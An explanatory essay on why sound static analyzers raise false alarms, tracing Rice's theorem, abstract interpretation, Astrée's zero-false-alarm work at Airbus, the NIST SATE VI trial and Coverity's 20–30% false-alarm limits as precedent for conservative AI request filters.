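# False-alarm rates of sound static analyzers as precedent for conservative AI safety checks

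## Why a checker that misses nothing raises false alarms

Static analyzers are programs that examine the code of other programs without running it. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices use them to look for run-time errors, which are faults that appear only while a program executes. Examples are dividing by zero, reading the eleventh entry of a ten-entry array, and overflow, where a number is too large for the memory that should hold it. The results range from a wrong value to a crash. In June 1996, an overflow caused the first Ariane 5 rocket to destroy itself about 40 seconds into its flight. According to *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2007), the rocket's builders had reused a 16-bit piece of code from Ariane 4.

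A static analyzer is sound if it never misses an error of the class it covers, under its stated assumptions. Soundness leads to false alarms, which are warnings about correct code. Software engineers have long experience with how many false alarms people will tolerate. That experience is relevant to the newer filters that screen requests to AI systems, especially conservative ones, which reject whatever they cannot show to be safe.

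### Proving the absence of errors and looking for bugs

Many static analyzers are unsound. In *Astrée*, Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues call these bug finders. Such tools report some errors of a given class but may miss others. A bug finder may be designed to skip code that is hard to analyze, ignore certain kinds of error, or use a simplified account of the programming language. If it reports nothing, the code may still contain errors it missed, whereas a sound analyzer that reports nothing has proved that no error of the class can occur.

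Testing, like bug finding, can miss errors because it checks only some of a program's possible executions. In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Cousot draws each possible execution as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. A sound analyzer computes a region that contains every curve, so if the region stays clear of the forbidden zone, no execution can reach an error. If the region overlaps the zone, a real execution may reach an error, or the overlap may contain only empty space between the curves, in which case the alarm is false.

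The words "under its stated assumptions" matter in practice. One example is Astrée, the sound C analyzer that Airbus has used on its flight software. Nobody can predict what a C program will do after an error such as a corrupted memory cell, so Astrée raises an alarm and then considers only the executions in which the error did not happen. Cousot notes that Astrée's guarantee is relative to the C standard and covers what an actual machine does only once no alarms remain.

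Claims of soundness can be tested. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which evaluators ran Astrée and a second analyzer, Frama-C, on a large collection of small programs with deliberate errors. A single incorrect finding would disqualify a tool, although the evaluators excused mismatches caused by differing definitions. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the trial, reported that both tools passed. The work also exposed thousands of mistakes in the collection's list of known errors.

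### Rice's theorem

No tool can be sound and also raise no false alarms. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, which shows that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what programs do for every program it is given. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, as with "Can this program ever divide by zero?"

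The reason is the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A perfect checker for division by zero can't exist because it would make this possible. We could take any program that contains no division (such programs can still compute anything computable) and add a last line that divides 1 by 0. The new program would divide by zero exactly when the original reaches its end, so the checker's answer would show whether the original stops.

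Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato extended the theorem to static analyzers in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. They model an analyzer as a procedure that always finishes and returns, for each program, one assertion from a fixed set, such as "the output lies between 1 and 5". The analyzer is sound if the assertion is true of the program, and precise if it is also the strongest true assertion in the set. They proved that, for assertions about what a program outputs for each input, a sound analyzer can be precise only if every assertion in the set holds for all programs or for none.

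Some verifiers take a program and a proposed assertion and answer either "true" or "don't know". A verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound, because it never confirms a false assertion, but it is useless. The same is true of a filter that blocks every request. A guarantee against misses therefore doesn't show, by itself, that a check is usable.

*AAA616*, a university course on program analysis (Oh, 2026), lists three properties that an analysis generally cannot have together: soundness, completeness (here, freedom from false alarms) and automation. Engineers who use a proof assistant keep the first two but supply steps of the proof by hand. The makers of Coverity, a commercial bug finder, deliberately gave up soundness to limit false alarms. Designers of sound automatic analyzers give up completeness, so their tools can raise false alarms.

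Cousot explains that Rice's theorem implies that for every sound analyzer, there is some error-free program it cannot clear without human help. The theorem does not determine how many false alarms an analyzer will raise, or imply that any particular program must trigger one. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) points out that for a finite class of programs, a suitable choice of method can in theory remove every false alarm. The developers of Astrée relied on this possibility when they specialized the analyzer for one family of control programs.

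### Over-approximation and a worked example

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977, is a general method for building sound analyzers. Such an analyzer computes with descriptions of sets of values instead of individual values, and each description covers every value that can occur. It may also cover values that cannot occur, and this excess is the over-approximation.

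Oh illustrates the idea with the sum 30 × 12 + 11 × 9, which equals 459. An analyzer that records only whether numbers are even or odd computes even × even + odd × odd and gets "odd", which is correct but much less precise than 459. The same reasoning proves that x × 12 + 9 × 11 is odd for every whole number x, which testers could not establish by trying values one at a time. But the analyzer cannot prove that x + x is always even. Because x may be even or odd, and the analyzer does not record that both terms are the same number, it adds two numbers of unknown parity, gets a result of unknown parity, and raises a false alarm.

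Ranges of numbers, or intervals, are another simple kind of description, and they lose the same sort of fact. Consider a program of three lines:

```
x = an input between 0 and 10
y = x
z = 1 / (x - y + 1)
```

Since y equals x, the divisor is always 1 and the program is safe. An analyzer that tracks only a separate interval for each variable records that x and y each lie between 0 and 10. The smallest difference these ranges allow is 0 − 10 = −10, and the largest is 10 − 0 = 10. Adding 1 gives a divisor between −9 and 11. Zero lies in that range, so a sound analyzer has to warn.

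If x and y are whole numbers, the two intervals allow 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of values, but the program can produce only the 11 pairs in which x and y are equal. Ten of the remaining pairs (0 and 1, 1 and 2, and so on up to 9 and 10) would make the divisor zero. The analyzer raises the alarm because of those ten pairs, none of which can occur.

Some losses of this kind have a simple fix. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of an instruction that subtracts 0.2X from X. With X between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 1, although the true range is 0 to 0.8. Their analyzer gets the correct range by first simplifying X − 0.2X to 0.8X. Such algebra works within a single expression, but in the three-line program an earlier line links x and y, and the analyzer has to carry that link forward.

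Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* describes one way to do so. For every pair of variables, the analyzer keeps upper limits on their sums and differences, written ±x ± y ≤ c, where c is a constant. (For two variables, these constraints outline a shape with at most eight sides, hence the name.) After the line y = x, the analyzer records x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0, so x − y must be 0, the divisor is exactly 1, and the alarm disappears.

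The gain costs computing time and memory. The comparison below also includes polyhedra, an older and more expressive kind of description.

| Description | What it can record | Cost as the number of variables, n, grows | Divisor in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A range for each variable | Time and memory proportional to n | −9 to 11, alarm |
| Octagons | Limits on sums and differences of two variables | Memory proportional to n², time to n³ | 1, no alarm |
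| Polyhedra | Linear inequalities among any number of variables | Memory exponential in n, in practice | 1, no alarm |

With ten times as many variables, an interval analysis takes about ten times as long and an octagon analysis about a thousand times as long. Blanchet and colleagues worked on programs of up to 132,000 lines in which the number of variables grew with the length of the code, so a single octagon for all the variables was impractical. They divided the variables into small groups and tracked relations only within some of the groups. This loses the relations between variables in different groups, so the analyzer can again raise a false alarm wherever safety depends on one of those relations.

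More expressive descriptions also cannot capture every fact. Suppose x and y are independent inputs between 0 and 10, and a program sets z = x + y and then divides by z − x − y + 1. The divisor is again always 1, but proving this requires a relation among three variables, and octagons can relate only two at a time. Polyhedra can express that relation, but they cannot express that y is the square of x, so an analyzer limited to them would raise a false alarm if a division were safe only for that reason. A designer can keep adding kinds of description, each requiring more computation, but by Rice's theorem none will suffice for all programs.

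Some false alarms come from missing information about the program's surroundings, not from the mathematics. Kästner and colleagues show a program that copies the position of a physical switch into a variable with room for only small numbers. As far as the code shows, the switch could deliver any integer, so Astrée reports a possible overflow. The real switch has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, so the value always fits. A more precise analysis of the program would not remove this alarm, because the switch's range is not in the program text. An engineer can remove it by stating the range in an annotation, but the proof then depends on the annotation, and someone has to check that it still holds whenever the program changes.

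### Two measures of false alarms

Someone must inspect each alarm and decide whether the error is real. Kästner and colleagues warn that this work is slow and prone to error, partly because false alarms can depend on one another. They report that in the past, engineers with long lists of alarms often fixed only the definite errors and left the rest unexamined, and so lost the proof that was the reason for using a sound analyzer.

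The problem is commonly measured in two ways. The false-alarm share is the number of false alarms divided by the number of all alarms. It matters to a developer looking at a warning, who wants to know how likely the warning is to waste their time. Delaitre and colleagues use its complement, precision, which is the proportion of warnings that are correct. The false-block rate, which is used for filters, is the number of harmless requests blocked divided by the number of all harmless requests. Its counterpart for code is the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct items checked, where an item is a place in the program where the error could in principle occur.

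Suppose a checker examines 10,000 correct items, along with some faulty ones, and raises 100 alarms, of which 20 are false. The share of alarms that are false is 20%, while the rate of false alarms per correct item is 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%, a hundred times lower.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many real errors the checker finds, while the rate per correct item does not. If the checker examines a second program, again with 10,000 correct items and 20 false alarms, but finds only 5 real errors, the rate is still 0.2% but the share rises to 20 out of 25, or 80%. In a program with no errors, the share is 100% whether the list contains one alarm or 5,000. For this reason, Delaitre and colleagues caution against applying false-positive figures from artificial test programs to real software. Their artificial programs contain one correct case for every faulty one, whereas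 faults are far rarer in production code. A tool that flags everything in such a balanced collection has a precision of 50%, even though its false-alarm rate per correct item is 100%.

Even a low alarm rate per item can mean a lot of work. In Cousot's example, a program has 500,000 places where an alarm is possible, so alarms at 1% of them would total 5,000, too many to check by hand. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a 5% rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to clear. Most published figures for software tools give the share of alarms that are false, while most figures for AI filters approximate the share of harmless requests that are blocked. Converting one into the other requires knowing how common real errors or harmful requests are and what share of them the check catches.

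A certified filter for an AI system comes with a proof that its verdict on a request will stay the same under any change of a specified kind, such as adding a few words. Some of these proofs hold only with a stated probability. If such a change can turn a harmful request into one that an innocent person might also send, a filter that gives both requests the same verdict must either block the innocent person or let the harmful request through. Designers of static analyzers face a similar choice between missing problems and raising false alarms, but theirs comes from Rice's theorem rather than from an overlap between harmful and harmless requests.

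## Astrée at Airbus and the reduction of false alarms to zero

In the 2000s, Airbus engineers ran the sound analyzer Astrée on aircraft control software and reduced its false alarms to zero. Astrée's developers had built it for one narrow kind of program, and they kept changing it when Airbus had problems with it.

### An analyzer for one family of programs

Airbus began looking for such a tool in 2001, when it was planning a new airplane with far more software than its predecessors and worried about the cost of testing it. According to *ASTRÉE: Abstract Interpretation in Practice* (Mauborgne, 2014), lecture slides by one of Astrée's developers, Airbus expected little from bug finders because its critical code contained few bugs, if any. It wanted proof that no errors remained, but could not hire highly trained specialists to produce it or spend time on many false alarms.

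Before Astrée, sound analyzers raised too many false alarms. According to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the developers' own web page, general-purpose analyzers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of the basic operations in a program. Patrick Cousot argued that designers could do much better by fitting an analyzer to one class of programs, and his group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris started work on Astrée in November 2001.

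Astrée's developers chose to analyze the programs that steer aircraft. Such a program sets its initial values, then repeats a single loop in which it reads the sensors, computes new commands, sends them out and waits for the next clock tick. Control engineers specify most of it as block diagrams, and a code generator turns the diagrams into C. The resulting code uses only a small part of the language. Blanchet and colleagues note that it never allocates memory while running and uses pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) only to pass data to functions.

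The developers began with a program from this family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat practically every alarm as false. They ran the analyzer, traced a few alarms to their origin, improved the analyzer and ran it again. One improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because a range that is too wide at one point in a program makes later ranges too wide.

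Many of the early alarms concerned counters of outside events. Interval arithmetic alone cannot rule out overflow in a counter that can increase on every pass through an endless loop. In the real system, the counter increases at most once per clock tick, and the computer runs for a limited time. The developers therefore added a hidden clock to the analysis and let the user state the maximum number of ticks, which bounds every such counter.

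Analyzing digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, required new mathematics. In an example on the École Normale Supérieure page, a filter computes each output as 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus terms that depend on the input. Suppose both earlier outputs lie between −100 and 100. Leaving the input aside, interval arithmetic allows a new output as large as 1.5 × 100 + 0.7 × 100 = 220. This bound grows without limit on later passes, so an interval analyzer reports a possible overflow. The actual outputs stay bounded because the last two outputs depend on each other and cannot keep taking the worst combination of values.

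Blanchet and colleagues captured this dependence with an ellipse. If X is the last output, Y the one before, and the filter computes aX − bY plus an input term, their analyzer looks for a number k such that

X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

holds on every pass. They showed that when b lies between 0 and 1 and a² is less than 4b, any k above a certain size (which depends on the input) will do: a pair of outputs inside the ellipse always leads to another pair inside it. In the example, a² is 2.25 and 4b is 2.8, so the condition holds. Astrée can then prove that the output stays between about −1,327 and 1,327.

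The analyzer the team started with raised 1,200 false alarms on a 132,000-line program. After the improvements, it raised 11, and only 3 on some versions. Blanchet and colleagues indicate that the program contains over 100,000 operations that could fail, so the false alarms fell from at most about 1.2% of those operations to about 0.01%. The share of alarms that were false stayed at 100%, because the program contained no real errors.

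Astrée soon eliminated the remaining alarms. According to the École Normale Supérieure page, in November 2003 it proved automatically that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, contained no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. The developers then extended Astrée to the software of the A380, which Airbus analyzed at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. Mauborgne reports that this software was 700,000 lines long and that the analysis took six hours and raised no false alarms.

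### From 467 alarms to none

These figures come from the people who built Astrée. Delmas and Souyris, two Airbus engineers, describe using it in *Astrée: from Research to Industry* (2007). They analyzed a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables, and each run took about six hours.

Before first running Astrée, the Airbus engineers had to describe the program's operating environment. They gave a range for every hardware input, limited the main loop to 3.6 million passes, and stated that the sine and cosine functions return values between −1 and 1. They also rewrote or removed some functions written in assembly language, which Astrée cannot read.

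The first run produced 467 alarms. Each alarm message identified the operation at fault and the chain of function calls leading to it, and usually gave the range of values that had caused the alarm. To investigate an alarm, an engineer worked backwards through the program, noting the range Astrée had computed for each variable, until a range widened sharply for no apparent reason. The engineer then copied the suspicious code into a small test program, where trying a remedy took far less than six hours.

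Three of the 467 alarms pointed to a single line in SYNC, a block of reusable code that the program used in several places. In one of them, the input ranged from about −5,000 to 6,700, while the computed output ranged from −1 million to 1.4 million, some 200 times wider. This output fed a second SYNC, whose own output could apparently be any number the variable could hold, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Astrée therefore reported possible overflows there and in later code that used the result.

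The cause was a step called widening, which analyzers need to finish analyzing loops. An analyzer computes the range of each variable after one pass through the loop, then after two, and continues until another pass adds nothing new. Some ranges never stop growing. Suppose x starts at 0 and every pass replaces it with 0.5x + 10. The upper limit becomes 10, then 15, then 17.5, and keeps getting closer to 20 without reaching it. Widening replaces the growing limit with the next number on a preset list. If the list is 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the limit goes from 10 to 100 as soon as a pass yields 15. From a range of 0 to 100, one more pass gives at most 60, which is inside the range, so the analyzer can stop. The resulting range, 0 to 100, is correct but much wider than the true one. Later passes can trim some of the excess.

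Frequent jumps can lose even more precision than this. Blanchet and colleagues describe a loop that computes two variables from each other. Each time the analyzer widens the range of one, the other grows past its own next number on the list, until neither has any limit. Widening less often gives such ranges time to settle.

Airbus could not solve the SYNC problem alone, because Astrée had no setting for it. Delmas and Souyris sent their small test program to the developers, who found that the tool was widening too often and delivered a new version that let users choose how often it widened. When Astrée widened half as often, all the SYNC alarms disappeared and 327 other alarms remained.

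Many of the interpolation alarms were in a function called G_P, which estimates values between the entries of a table. Its last instruction divides by the difference between two neighboring entries. In the case Delmas and Souyris examined, neighboring entries always differ by more than 1, so the divisor cannot be zero.

A made-up table shows why Astrée raised an alarm anyway. Suppose the entries are 0, 5 and 12, and the function may use either the first and second entries or the second and third. The lower entry is then from 0 to 5, and the upper entry from 5 to 12. Subtracting these ranges gives a range of 0 to 12 for the divisor, which includes zero, because the separate ranges leave out the fact that the two entries are neighbors. If the analyzer examines the two cases separately, it gets divisors of 5 − 0 = 5 and 12 − 5 = 7.

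Delmas and Souyris made Astrée split the cases in this way by inserting two directives into G_P, marking where the splitting should begin and end. This removed all the alarms inside the function and many in code that used its results, leaving 11 of the 327 alarms.

At least two of the last 11 alarms were true. One concerned an instruction that divides by the sum of two hardware registers. The program first tests that each register holds at least 25, but it reads both registers again for the division. The hardware can change a register at any time, so the program may divide by values it did not test. Delmas and Souyris counted this as a real possible division by zero.

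Souyris and Delmas describe the other true alarm in a companion paper on the same program, *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*. The result of an addition, 3,090,427,953, is too large for the variable that receives it. The C standard leaves the outcome to the compiler. Most compilers handle it the way the programmer presumably wanted, and rewriting one constant removes the problem.

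Delmas and Souyris report reducing the number of alarms to zero, while the companion paper claims this only for false alarms. The difference is small, since an engineer removes a true alarm by correcting the code. Neither paper explains what the other nine alarms were or how many working hours this took.

Better analysis removed 456 of the original 467 alarms. Those 456 must have been false, because a sound analyzer cannot clear an operation that can fail, so at least 98% of the original alarms were false. An engineer checking the original list at random would have looked at dozens of alarms before finding a real problem, but Airbus still considered the tool worth using.

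One reason is that many of the 467 alarms could be removed together. The engineers started with functions that the program used in many places and with alarms that arose early in the flow of data. One new setting then removed 140 alarms, and one pair of directives removed 316.

### Why Airbus had to resolve every alarm

Airbus wanted to prove that no run-time error could ever occur, and a single unexplained alarm would leave that unproved. A team using a bug finder, by contrast, can stop when further warnings no longer seem worth the effort and still benefit from the bugs it has fixed.

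An unexplained alarm can also conceal others. As the previous section explained, Astrée continues after an alarm only with the executions in which the error did not happen. Delmas and Souyris illustrate the consequence with a few lines of C, given here in simplified form:

```
t = an array with 4 entries, numbered 0 to 3
x = 1
t[i] = 0        (i is between 0 and 10)
y = 1 / x
```

Astrée raises an alarm on the third line, because i may be larger than 3, but not on the fourth. If i is larger than 3, the third line writes a zero outside the array, possibly into the memory that holds x, in which case the fourth line divides by zero. Astrée does not report this because, after the third line, it considers only values of i from 0 to 3.

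If the alarm on the third line is false, then i never exceeds 3, the analyzer has ignored nothing that can actually happen, and the fourth line is safe. If the alarm is true, the lack of an alarm on the fourth line doesn't show that the line is safe until someone corrects the third. An engineer cannot tell whether the alarm is false without investigating, so the code without alarms is certain to be safe only after someone has explained every alarm.

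The engineers could have left the false alarms on the list and proved by hand that each was impossible, which Airbus accepted as a last resort. Because this manual review is slow and prone to error, Souyris and Delmas concluded that for industrial use the number of false alarms has to be zero. With an empty list, the engineers also don't have to reason about individual alarms when they rerun the analysis on a new version of the program.

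### What the zero depended on

Reaching zero false alarms depended first on the kind of code being analyzed. Astrée does not handle programs that request memory as they run or functions that call themselves, and its special methods for clocks and digital filters help only with programs that contain them. It is much less clear whether anyone could specialize a safety filter for open-ended text in the same way, since people's requests follow no common template.

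Delmas and Souyris also tried Astrée on an avionics program outside the family, which converts data from one format to another. It did little arithmetic on fractions and relied heavily on tables. Astrée still raised few false alarms, but one of them took a good deal of work. The program looked up a starting position and a number of entries in one table, then read that many entries from a second table. The starting position could be as high as 1,117 and the number of entries as high as 342, so Astrée calculated that the program might read up to position 1,117 + 341 = 1,458, past the end of the meaningful data at position 1,118. The alarm was false because high starting positions always came with small numbers of entries, so the program never read past the end of the data.

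The engineers again told Astrée to split the cases. It now found the correct limit on the sum of the two numbers, but the alarm stayed. The user could do nothing more, so the developers had to improve how two parts of the analyzer, intervals and octagons, exchanged information.

Airbus also had to supply facts about the world outside the program, like the range of the switch in the previous section, and Astrée could not check them. Souyris and Delmas distinguish these facts from hints, such as a request to split cases. The tool still covers every case when it is given a hint, so an unhelpful hint wastes computing time but cannot invalidate the proof. A stated fact narrows the set of executions that the proof covers, so Astrée can miss a real error if the fact is wrong.

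Some of these facts, such as the range of the sine function, are beyond dispute, but others, such as the limit of 3.6 million passes through the main loop, depend on how people use the aircraft. If each pass takes 10 milliseconds, which Souyris and Delmas mention as typical of such programs, the limit corresponds to ten hours of continuous operation, and the proof would not apply to a computer that ran longer.

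A user can therefore reach zero alarms by stating convenient assumptions as facts until the alarms stop. Nothing suggests that Airbus did this, but a reader cannot tell from the number of remaining alarms whether a user has done so.

The third condition was a supplier willing to change the product for one customer. Astrée's developers intervened in both of the analyses Delmas and Souyris describe, and the customer had to reveal how its programs worked and provide realistic examples. Delmas and Souyris warned that any change to a program could make the analyzer too imprecise again and require the supplier to adapt it. They concluded that a specialized tool requires a one-to-one relationship between customer and supplier. Airlines keep aircraft in service for decades, and a university group could not maintain such a relationship indefinitely. Mauborgne recounts that the partners decided in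 2008 to pass Astrée's development and sale to AbsInt, a German software company.

Users also needed some skill. Delmas and Souyris call themselves non-experts, meaning that they were not specialists in abstract interpretation. But they write in the companion paper that users must know its basic principles and be comfortable reading code.

### AstréeA and concurrent software

The programs in the family Astrée was built for are also easier to analyze because they do one thing at a time, in a fixed order. Many newer avionics programs consist of several tasks, or threads, that take turns on the processor and share memory. One thread may change a variable while another is in the middle of using it. A sound analyzer has to allow for every order in which this can happen, and there are far too many to examine one by one.

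The same research group built AstréeA, a version of Astrée for multithreaded programs. Miné's *AstréeA* describes the tool's main test case, avionics code with about a dozen threads and more than 1.5 million lines. The first prototype analyzed each thread separately. For each shared variable, it collected the range of values that the other threads might write and assumed that any of them could appear at any moment. This method was sound and finished in a few tens of hours, but it produced a few tens of thousands of alarms.

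The developers then specialized the tool as they had specialized Astrée. They made it track some relations between shared variables and use the operating system's rules for choosing the next thread. On this aircraft, all threads share one processor core and a thread with higher priority always goes first, which rules out many orders of events. Around 2015, the tool reported about 1,000 alarms.

| Program | Lines of C | First count of alarms | Later counts | Source |
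|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-control software | 132,000 | 1,200 | 11, or 3 on some versions | Blanchet and colleagues |
| Control program at Airbus | about 200,000 | 467 | 327, then 11, then 0 | Delmas and Souyris |
| Concurrent avionics software | over 1.5 million | a few tens of thousands | about 1,000 | Miné |

For a program of this size, 1,000 alarms is a reasonable result, at about 0.7 per thousand lines compared with 2.3 in the first Airbus run with Astrée. But there is no proof until someone has investigated all 1,000.

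The team did not consider the tool ready. In *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, a project summary written for ANR, the French research funding agency, Delmas acknowledges that after four years the prototype could analyze the full program but still raised many alarms. He gives zero false alarms as the goal and high precision as the condition for industrial use. Miné called AstréeA a work in progress and expected further specialization to improve it. The original Astrée had gone from the start of development to a proof for the A340 in two years. AstréeA used the same method and involved many of the same people, but its target programs were harder to analyze. The work took much longer, and the tool had not reached zero false alarms when Miné wrote.

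### What NIST tested

Almost all the evidence so far comes from Astrée's developers or from Airbus, which worked closely with them. The NIST trial described in the previous section, which Astrée and Frama-C both passed, is an outside check. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black and Walia, 2020) lists the trial's three criteria. The tool's makers must claim that it is sound, the tool must reach a definite finding about at least 75% of the places where a given error could occur, and none of its findings may be wrong.

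Only the 75% requirement concerns false alarms. When a sound analyzer raises no alarm at a place in the code, that counts as a finding that the place is free of the error. An alarm may mean only that the tool could not decide, and Black accepts such answers as unavoidable in the conference slides *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*. An analyzer that raised alarms almost everywhere would decide very little and should fail the requirement.

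However, NIST did not test this requirement. Delaitre and colleagues explain that they never counted the places where errors could occur, so they could not calculate the percentage. They believed that Astrée met the requirement because it had produced thousands of warnings. They did check whether every known error appeared among the warnings, but a tool that flagged every line of code would also pass that check. The trial is good evidence that Astrée does not miss errors of the kinds tested, but it did not measure how many false alarms the tool raises.

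The conditions were also favorable, since the test programs were only about 200 lines long and AbsInt supplied the initial configuration and stand-ins for missing library functions. Even so, the testers needed three or four full days to get the tools to report the errors they were interested in.

In one group of test programs, an alarm kept Astrée from reaching real errors. The programs used a C function that reserves temporary memory. Astrée's model of this function allowed for it to fail, so Astrée reported a possible failure and stopped analyzing. The testers considered many of these alarms spurious and no longer required Astrée to find the errors in the affected programs.

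AbsInt's own account, *Astrée satisfies NIST's sound-analysis criteria*, is more generous. It states that Astrée reported all 18,954 errors in its part of the trial, which agrees with NIST's conclusion. It also says that a tool must have a low false-alarm rate to satisfy the criteria, although NIST measured no such rate, and that only two of the at least four tools NIST considered passed. Frama-C's *SATE VI Workshop* (2019) confirms that at least four tools took part. However, Black's slides from the same period show that NIST had not yet found time to analyze the others, and the final report evaluates only Astrée and Frama-C. The published record therefore does not show that the remaining tools failed.

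### Astrée outside avionics

AbsInt lists many customers in other industries. According to its *Fast and sound static analysis*, Framatome uses Astrée on control systems for nuclear reactors, MTU Friedrichshafen uses it on emergency generators for power plants, and the car-parts maker Bosch bought a worldwide license after a pilot project that began in 2018. The company also states that in 2008 Astrée proved that a version of the docking software for a European cargo spacecraft had no run-time errors. It advertises that Astrée can produce "exactly zero false alarms", but it names only the Airbus flight-control software as an example and gives no alarm counts for the other customers.

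Bosch researchers Hecking-Harbusch, Quante and Schlund (2023) give a less favorable account in *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry*. They report that developers often find sound analysis burdensome because it runs for a long time and raises many false alarms. They used Astrée on software for driver assistance, braking and cruise control, where many teams write separate modules that only later come together in one system.

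This way of working leaves two options, and both lead to false alarms. If developers wait for the complete system, they find errors late, when fixing them is expensive, and the program may be so large that Astrée can analyze it only at low precision. If they analyze each module on its own, Astrée has no information about how the rest of the system will use it. The analysis must then cover calls to the module's functions in any order and with any input, including many that never occur.

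Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues tried to supply the missing context automatically. Their software attaches contracts to functions. A contract states what a function requires and what it guarantees. For example, a square-root function's contract might require an input that is not negative and guarantee a result that is not negative. When Astrée analyzes a module that calls this function, it assumes the guarantee and checks that the module meets the requirement. When it analyzes the function itself, it assumes the requirement and checks the guarantee. Each statement assumed in one analysis is therefore checked in another, which makes it safer than the facts that Airbus engineers stated about hardware inputs. The software derives most contracts from interface descriptions and from earlier results on other modules, and it repeats the analysis as the contracts improve.

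On the braking software, this cut the number of alarms by about half and increased the amount of code covered by about half. Developers got their first results within a few days, whereas learning to use Astrée properly without this help could take up to a month. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues found that the early results were often useful enough to make developers want to continue. The developers in these projects wanted to find errors early and had little time. The researchers judged the method by how much it reduced the alarms and did not require it to eliminate them.

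## Coverity and the choice to miss errors to keep false alarms low

The makers of Coverity, a bug finder for C, C++ and Java, gave up the kind of proof that Airbus wanted and let their tool miss errors so that most of its warnings would point to real errors. They sold it to ordinary software companies, whose programs had little in common and whose programmers often didn't want to learn how an analyzer works.

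In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) explain why Coverity chose to miss some errors to keep false alarms low. The tool grew out of a Stanford research project, went on sale in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. Bessey and colleagues had all worked for the company or advised it, and their evidence about false alarms comes from sales visits and customer support. They ran no experiment, and they warn against drawing lessons from a single company.

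### Searching paths for broken rules

Coverity looks for places where a program breaks a rule that its programmers should follow. One common rule concerns locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same time. A program that takes a lock must later release it, or other parts may wait forever. Chou, Chelf and colleagues, in *A couple billion lines of code later*, slides for a talk by the Stanford professor Dawson Engler, show a violation in the Linux operating system, given here in simplified form:

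```
take the lock
if count is 0:
    return
release the lock
```

The tool follows each path through the code and records whether the program holds the lock. If count is not 0, the program takes the lock and releases it. If count is 0, the program returns while still holding the lock, and the tool reports an error.

This method can raise false alarms about paths that no execution takes. Suppose a program takes a lock if a setting is on and later releases it if the same setting is on, and nothing changes the setting in between. A tool that doesn't connect the two tests will also consider a path where the setting is on at the first test and off at the second, and report that the program never releases the lock. A sound analyzer has to warn whenever it cannot rule out such a path, but Coverity's makers were free to ignore the code. Bessey and colleagues write that they left out constructs that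 caused many false alarms or were hard to analyze, and sometimes skipped whole functions or files.

The number of paths was another problem. Each further test can double it, so 20 tests in a row can produce over a million paths. To save time, the tool stops following a path when it reaches a point it has visited before and has nothing new to record. Chou and colleagues explain that it compares the path with a combined record of all earlier visits. If one path arrived holding lock A and another holding lock B, the record lists both locks. A third path that holds A and B together adds nothing to the record, so the tool stops without examining the code with both locks held and misses any error that only the combination causes. This shortcut once caused the tool to miss a division by zero in a potential customer's code, and the company lost a very large sale even though the tool had found many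 other bugs.

Skipping code could also increase the number of bugs found. Companies often write code that violates the C standard but that their own compiler accepts. If one such construct is in a file that every other file includes, a tool that rejects any file containing code it can't parse will check nothing. Coverity's engineers usually had the tool delete the construct and analyze the rest.

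Engler argued that soundness is often a distraction. A sound tool can guarantee only fairly weak properties, and Engler thought the initial analysis finds most of the bugs, so engineers should work on whatever will uncover the next large group. Many customers could not have used a complete list of bugs anyway. Bessey and colleagues observed that companies with fewer than about 1,000 reported bugs tended to fix them all, while companies with more recorded the existing bugs and fixed only new ones.

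### The limits of 30% and 20%

In the experience of Bessey and colleagues, tools whose reports are more than 30% false alarms "easily cause problems" because people ignore them and the real bugs get lost among the false ones. They aimed for less than 20% in checkers they considered stable. When they had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, they usually chose the latter.

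Two early checkers illustrate what these limits allow. Both look for contradictions in how a program treats a pointer that may be null, meaning that it points to nothing. According to Chou and colleagues, one checker flags code that tests whether a pointer is null and then uses it even if it is. On Linux, it found 79 errors and raised 26 false alarms, so 25% of its reports were false alarms. The other flags code that uses the pointer before testing it. It found 102 errors and raised 4 false alarms, a rate of about 4%, and was the only one of the two that would have met the 20% target.

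Bessey and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 30%, or how customers behaved at 25% or 40%. The slides repeat the figure but add that some users, including security specialists, accept 70% or more. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls that when he was a graduate student, researchers assumed nobody would use a tool with many false alarms. He later saw developer communities tolerate them, at least in some fields. The 30% figure is therefore a rule of thumb from one company's customers, most of whom could choose whether to read the warnings. Google later set a stricter limit of 10%, but counted false alarms differently.

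Bessey and colleagues also found that people tended to dismiss the whole tool if roughly the first three warnings were false. If each warning had an independent 20% chance of being false, the first three would all be false in 0.8% of trials, compared with 12.5% if the chance were 50%. The real risk is probably higher, because one weakness in an analyzer can cause many false alarms at once, as Airbus found with Astrée.

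Coverity was particularly exposed to this risk because of how it sold the tool. An engineer visited a potential customer, ran the tool on millions of lines of unfamiliar code in the morning and presented the results that afternoon, with no time to remove false alarms by hand. A single silly false alarm could also lead rivals to mock the employee who had argued for buying the tool.

### Correct warnings that developers called false

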